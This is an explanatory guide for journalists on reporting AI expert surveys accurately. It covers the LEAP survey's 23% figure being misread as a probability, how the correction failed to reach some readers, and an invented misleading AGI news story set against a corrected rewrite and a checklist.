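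Some of the same researchers then ran a randomized trial, which Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019) reported in *Claims of causality in health news*. Nine press offices supplied 312 press releases, and the team randomly assigned some of them to have their headlines and main claims matched to the strength of the evidence. News headlines fitted the evidence in 56% of cases for this group and 52% for the others. The difference was small partly because the press releases didn't always end up with the assigned wording. When grouped by the wording actually used, the figures were 60% and 32%, but that comparison is no longer randomized. The more careful press releases got as much coverage as the others, which is relevant to survey authors who fear that nobody will report a result with its conditions attached.

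In *The Effects of Subtle Misinformation in News Headlines* (2014), Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues had people read complete articles under different headlines. In one article, burglaries had risen slightly over the past year but fallen by much more over a decade, and the headline stressed either the rise or the fall. Headlines that stressed the lesser point affected what people remembered of factual articles and what they concluded from opinion pieces.

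If the same is true of AGI stories, an accurate fourth paragraph won't fully correct the impression left by the headline "Experts expect AGI by 2047". Many people also see only the headline, so an editor should check it as a separate claim.

### The 23% that was not a probability

The researchers who ran LEAP made the mistake themselves. In the first wave, in the summer of 2025, panelists read descriptions of three scenarios for the end of 2030: slow progress, moderate progress and the rapid progress described earlier. The question was "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario "as best matching the general level of AI progress". So the panelists were predicting the result of a future vote among themselves. On average, the experts predicted 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow progress.

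In their November 10, 2025 report, Murphy and colleagues presented these vote shares as probabilities. They wrote that the average expert thought there was "a 23% chance" that the world would most closely resemble the rapid scenario. In a footnote, they described the question in yet another way, as the probability that panelists will choose each scenario.

Two invented panelists show why the difference matters:

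- Dana thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. If it happens, she expects the whole panel to choose "rapid", and if it doesn't, nobody. The average share she expects is 23%.

- Eli thinks there is only a 5% chance of rapid progress. If it happens, he expects 80% of the panel to choose "rapid". But he also thinks that 20% will choose it in any other case, because people disagree about what counts as rapid. The average share he expects is 0.05 × 80% + 0.95 × 20%, which is also 23%.

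They give the same answer, though one thinks rapid progress is more than four times as likely as the other does. Dana might also have answered 0%, since she thinks that is the single most likely result of the vote. Nobody can work out either person's probability from the answer alone.

The person who noticed was Yarrow Bouchard, on the Effective Altruism Forum, in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025). Bouchard's original complaint was a different one, that even the slow scenario was very ambitious. It includes household robots that can load a dishwasher, and AI that handles about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours. Murphy and colleagues had summarized it as progress that will "plateau at close-to-current levels", which hardly fits. (One of them replied on the forum that some people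 thought the slow scenario had already been achieved.)

On November 14 Bouchard added the exact wording of the question to the post, and on November 20 added the objection that the answers weren't probabilities. Bouchard compared the answers to an election forecast. If a model predicts that a candidate will get 55% of the vote, that doesn't mean the candidate has a 55% chance of winning. The chance may be much higher.

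The author who replied on the forum, without speaking for the institute, agreed to add the words "best matching" but defended the use of probabilities. Because the question asks what the panel will say, the institute can count the votes in 2030 and reward the people who predicted them well. If it had asked only whether progress would be rapid, people might still be arguing about the answer in 2030. This is a good reason to ask the question, but it doesn't turn the answers into probabilities.

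Another forum user, titotal, then raised the matter with the institute. By December 2 the institute had changed the report to say that the average expert predicted that "23% of LEAP panelists will say" the rapid scenario fits best. It also changed its announcement on the forum. On December 6 titotal published a full analysis, which argued that many respondents had probably confused the chance of rapid progress, the chance that the panel will choose "rapid" and the share of panelists who will choose it, since even the authors had confused them. At least one respondent admitted doing so.

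If titotal is right, new wording can't fully fix the result, because the 23% would then be an average of answers to different questions. The safest course for a reporter is to leave the figure out. It comes from only one of 18 questions, and most of the report doesn't depend on it. But that question came closer than the others to what people want to know about the next few years, so it was an obvious one to quote.

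### Whether the correction reached readers

Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reported that the experts gave the technology leaders' timeline "only a 23% chance of actually happening". The number came from the original report, and the reporter could have found the mistake only by reading the question in the appendix. An April 2026 copy of the article, from four months after the institute's revision, still has the sentence and has no correction note.

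Wladawsky-Berger quoted the corrected sentence in December 2025 but used the old wording, "23% chance," further down in the same post. Uncorrected copies of the report are still online, including one on the site ETC Journal. The title page gives November 10, 2025, as the date of first release, so a reporter who finds such a copy has no sign that a newer version exists.

Nobody appears to have checked systematically whether news outlets corrected this figure, or the other errors in AGI stories. Gizmodo's headline can stand, since other answers in the report also suggest that the panel expected less than company leaders did. The sentence with the 23% needs a note, which could read:

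> Correction: An earlier version of this article said that experts gave rapid AI progress by 2030 a 23% chance. The experts were asked what share of the panel will say in 2030 that "rapid" best describes the progress made, and their average answer was 23%.

AI Impacts, by contrast, was mostly dealing with other people's misunderstandings of its survey. In October 2025 Grace published the FAQ cited in earlier sections on how the team assigned questions and who didn't respond. She wrote that various misunderstandings had "proliferated", and she partly blamed her own team, whose 2022 blog post about the survey had been "terse".

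In the FAQ, Grace addresses the common misunderstandings one at a time, answering several with a plain "No" before giving the evidence. A reporter who has heard that hardly anyone answered the extinction questions can check this in a minute. But the FAQ came out three years after the 2022 survey, when people had already repeated the claims about that survey in talks, in magazine essays and on television. Grace wrote it so that the same misunderstandings wouldn't affect the results of the 2024 round, and it is little help to people who read the earlier stories.

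It is also a defense of the survey by the person who leads it, so a reporter should read the critics as well. Corrections also need checking. Grace labels two rounds "2022" in a footnote that lists the median extinction answers from each round, and the second one must be 2023.

Before a survey, she says, her team has test respondents explain what they think each question means and how they arrive at an answer. This would be useful to anyone who writes survey questions. A few such conversations might have shown the LEAP team that people were reading "what percent of LEAP panelists" as "what chance".

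### One story from start to finish

Here is an invented story of 150 words, of the kind an outlet could have run when the journal published the 2023 survey in October 2025:

> **Experts expect AGI by 2047, with a 5% chance of extinction**
>
> Artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive by 2047, according to the largest survey of AI experts to date. The new study, published in the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research, asked 2,778 leading experts when machines will match human intelligence. Their consensus is 13 years earlier than a year ago, as researchers rethink their forecasts in the wake of ChatGPT. Society will then take another 69 years to adopt the technology, with all jobs automated by 2116. But the experts also warn of a dark side. They calculate a 5% chance that AGI will wipe out humanity when it arrives, and half of all AI researchers put the risk above 10%. The findings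 will disappoint the bosses of big technology companies, who have been saying that AGI is only two or three years away. Scientists, it seems, regard such promises as little more than marketing hype.

An editor who checked only the numbers would probably pass it. Every figure about the survey is in the paper or follows from it by subtraction, and the faults are in the words around the figures:

| Phrase | Fault |
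|---|---|
| "expect AGI by 2047" | The forecast was a 50% chance, so the opposite is equally likely. |
| "with a 5% chance of extinction" | This is the median answer to a separate question. Next to 2047 it looks like a risk by that year. |
| "AGI will arrive" | The question was about HLMI, and about when somebody could build it if nothing seriously disrupts science. |
| "largest survey ... to date" | The paper has this claim, but University College London had since run a larger survey. |
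| "new study" | People answered in October 2023. |
| "2,778 leading experts" | Only 1,714 of them contributed to the 2047 figure, and one co-authored paper was enough for an invitation. |
| "match human intelligence" | The machines had to do every task better than human workers, and more cheaply. |
| "consensus" | The year comes from averaging answers that differed enormously. |
| "than a year ago, as researchers rethink" | The comparison is between 2022 and 2023, mostly with different respondents, and nobody asked them about ChatGPT. |
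| "another 69 years to adopt the technology" | The date for occupations is also about what is possible, and it came from a separate group. |
| "all jobs automated by 2116" | This was a 50% chance that all jobs could be automated. |
| "calculate" | Respondents made rough guesses. |
| "wipe out humanity when it arrives" | The outcomes included permanent disempowerment, and most versions of the question had no time limit. |
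| "half of all AI researchers put the risk above 10%" | About half of the respondents to one version gave 10% or more. On another version it was 38%. |
| "Scientists ... regard such promises as" | The survey did not ask about executives' forecasts. |

This version has the same length:

> **50% chance by 2047 that AI can beat humans at every task: survey**
>
> AI researchers surveyed in October 2023 gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047, and a 10% chance by 2027, if nothing seriously disrupts science. The forecast averages the answers of 1,714 people, who disagreed widely. Other respondents, who were asked about occupations instead of tasks, gave a 50% chance by 2116. The survey team does not know why the dates differ so much. Neither question was about when employers would use such machines. Depending on the question, between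 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI will lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Most versions of that question had no time limit. The research group AI Impacts invited people who had recently published at leading AI venues. Of those, 15% answered, and the rest may hold different views.

A second editor can check most of this against the abstract, which gives the month of the survey, both HLMI dates, the 2116 date and the range from 38% to 51%. The figure 1,714 is in the passage that defines HLMI, the authors admit the gap shortly after that, and the response rate is in the methods appendix.

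The rewrite leaves out the 5% because the range from 38% to 51% is more informative. The range shows that many respondents saw a substantial risk, that many others didn't, and that the question's wording affected the answers. The rewrite also leaves out the 13-year change from the previous survey, because there was no room to explain what it compares. The comparison with company bosses would need a separate story.

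A version for December 2026 would also have to take account of the 2024 round.

### A checklist, and what to do with room for one number

For a story on deadline, these checks catch most of the errors described so far:

1. Find the exact wording of the question, in the questionnaire or an appendix, and compare it with the abstract.

2. Next to each percentage, write down whether it is a probability, a share of respondents or, as in LEAP, a predicted share of votes.

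3. Next to each year, write down its probability, the event and any "if".

4. Find out when people answered, how many answered that particular question, and what share of those invited took part.

5. Look for a newer round of the survey and for a revised version of the report, preferably on the authors' own site.

6. Keep risk figures apart from dates, and don't mention an executive's forecast without that person's own definition of AGI.

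7. Read the headline by itself, as if the story didn't exist.

If an outlet publishes an error, it should correct the headline and text, add a note that gives both the original claim and the correct one, and tell any site that republished the story.

Sometimes there is room for only one number, as in a phone alert or a caption. The number should then belong to the subject of the story, and a writer shouldn't try to fit a date and a risk into the same line. For a story about timing, the probability can go into words:

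> Even chance by 2047 that AI can do every task better than people, researchers say in 2023 survey

The alert can leave out the survey year if it links to a story that gives the year near the top, but it needs to keep the words "even chance". If those words don't fit, it is better to drop 2047 and write that researchers disagree about when AI could outperform people at every task.
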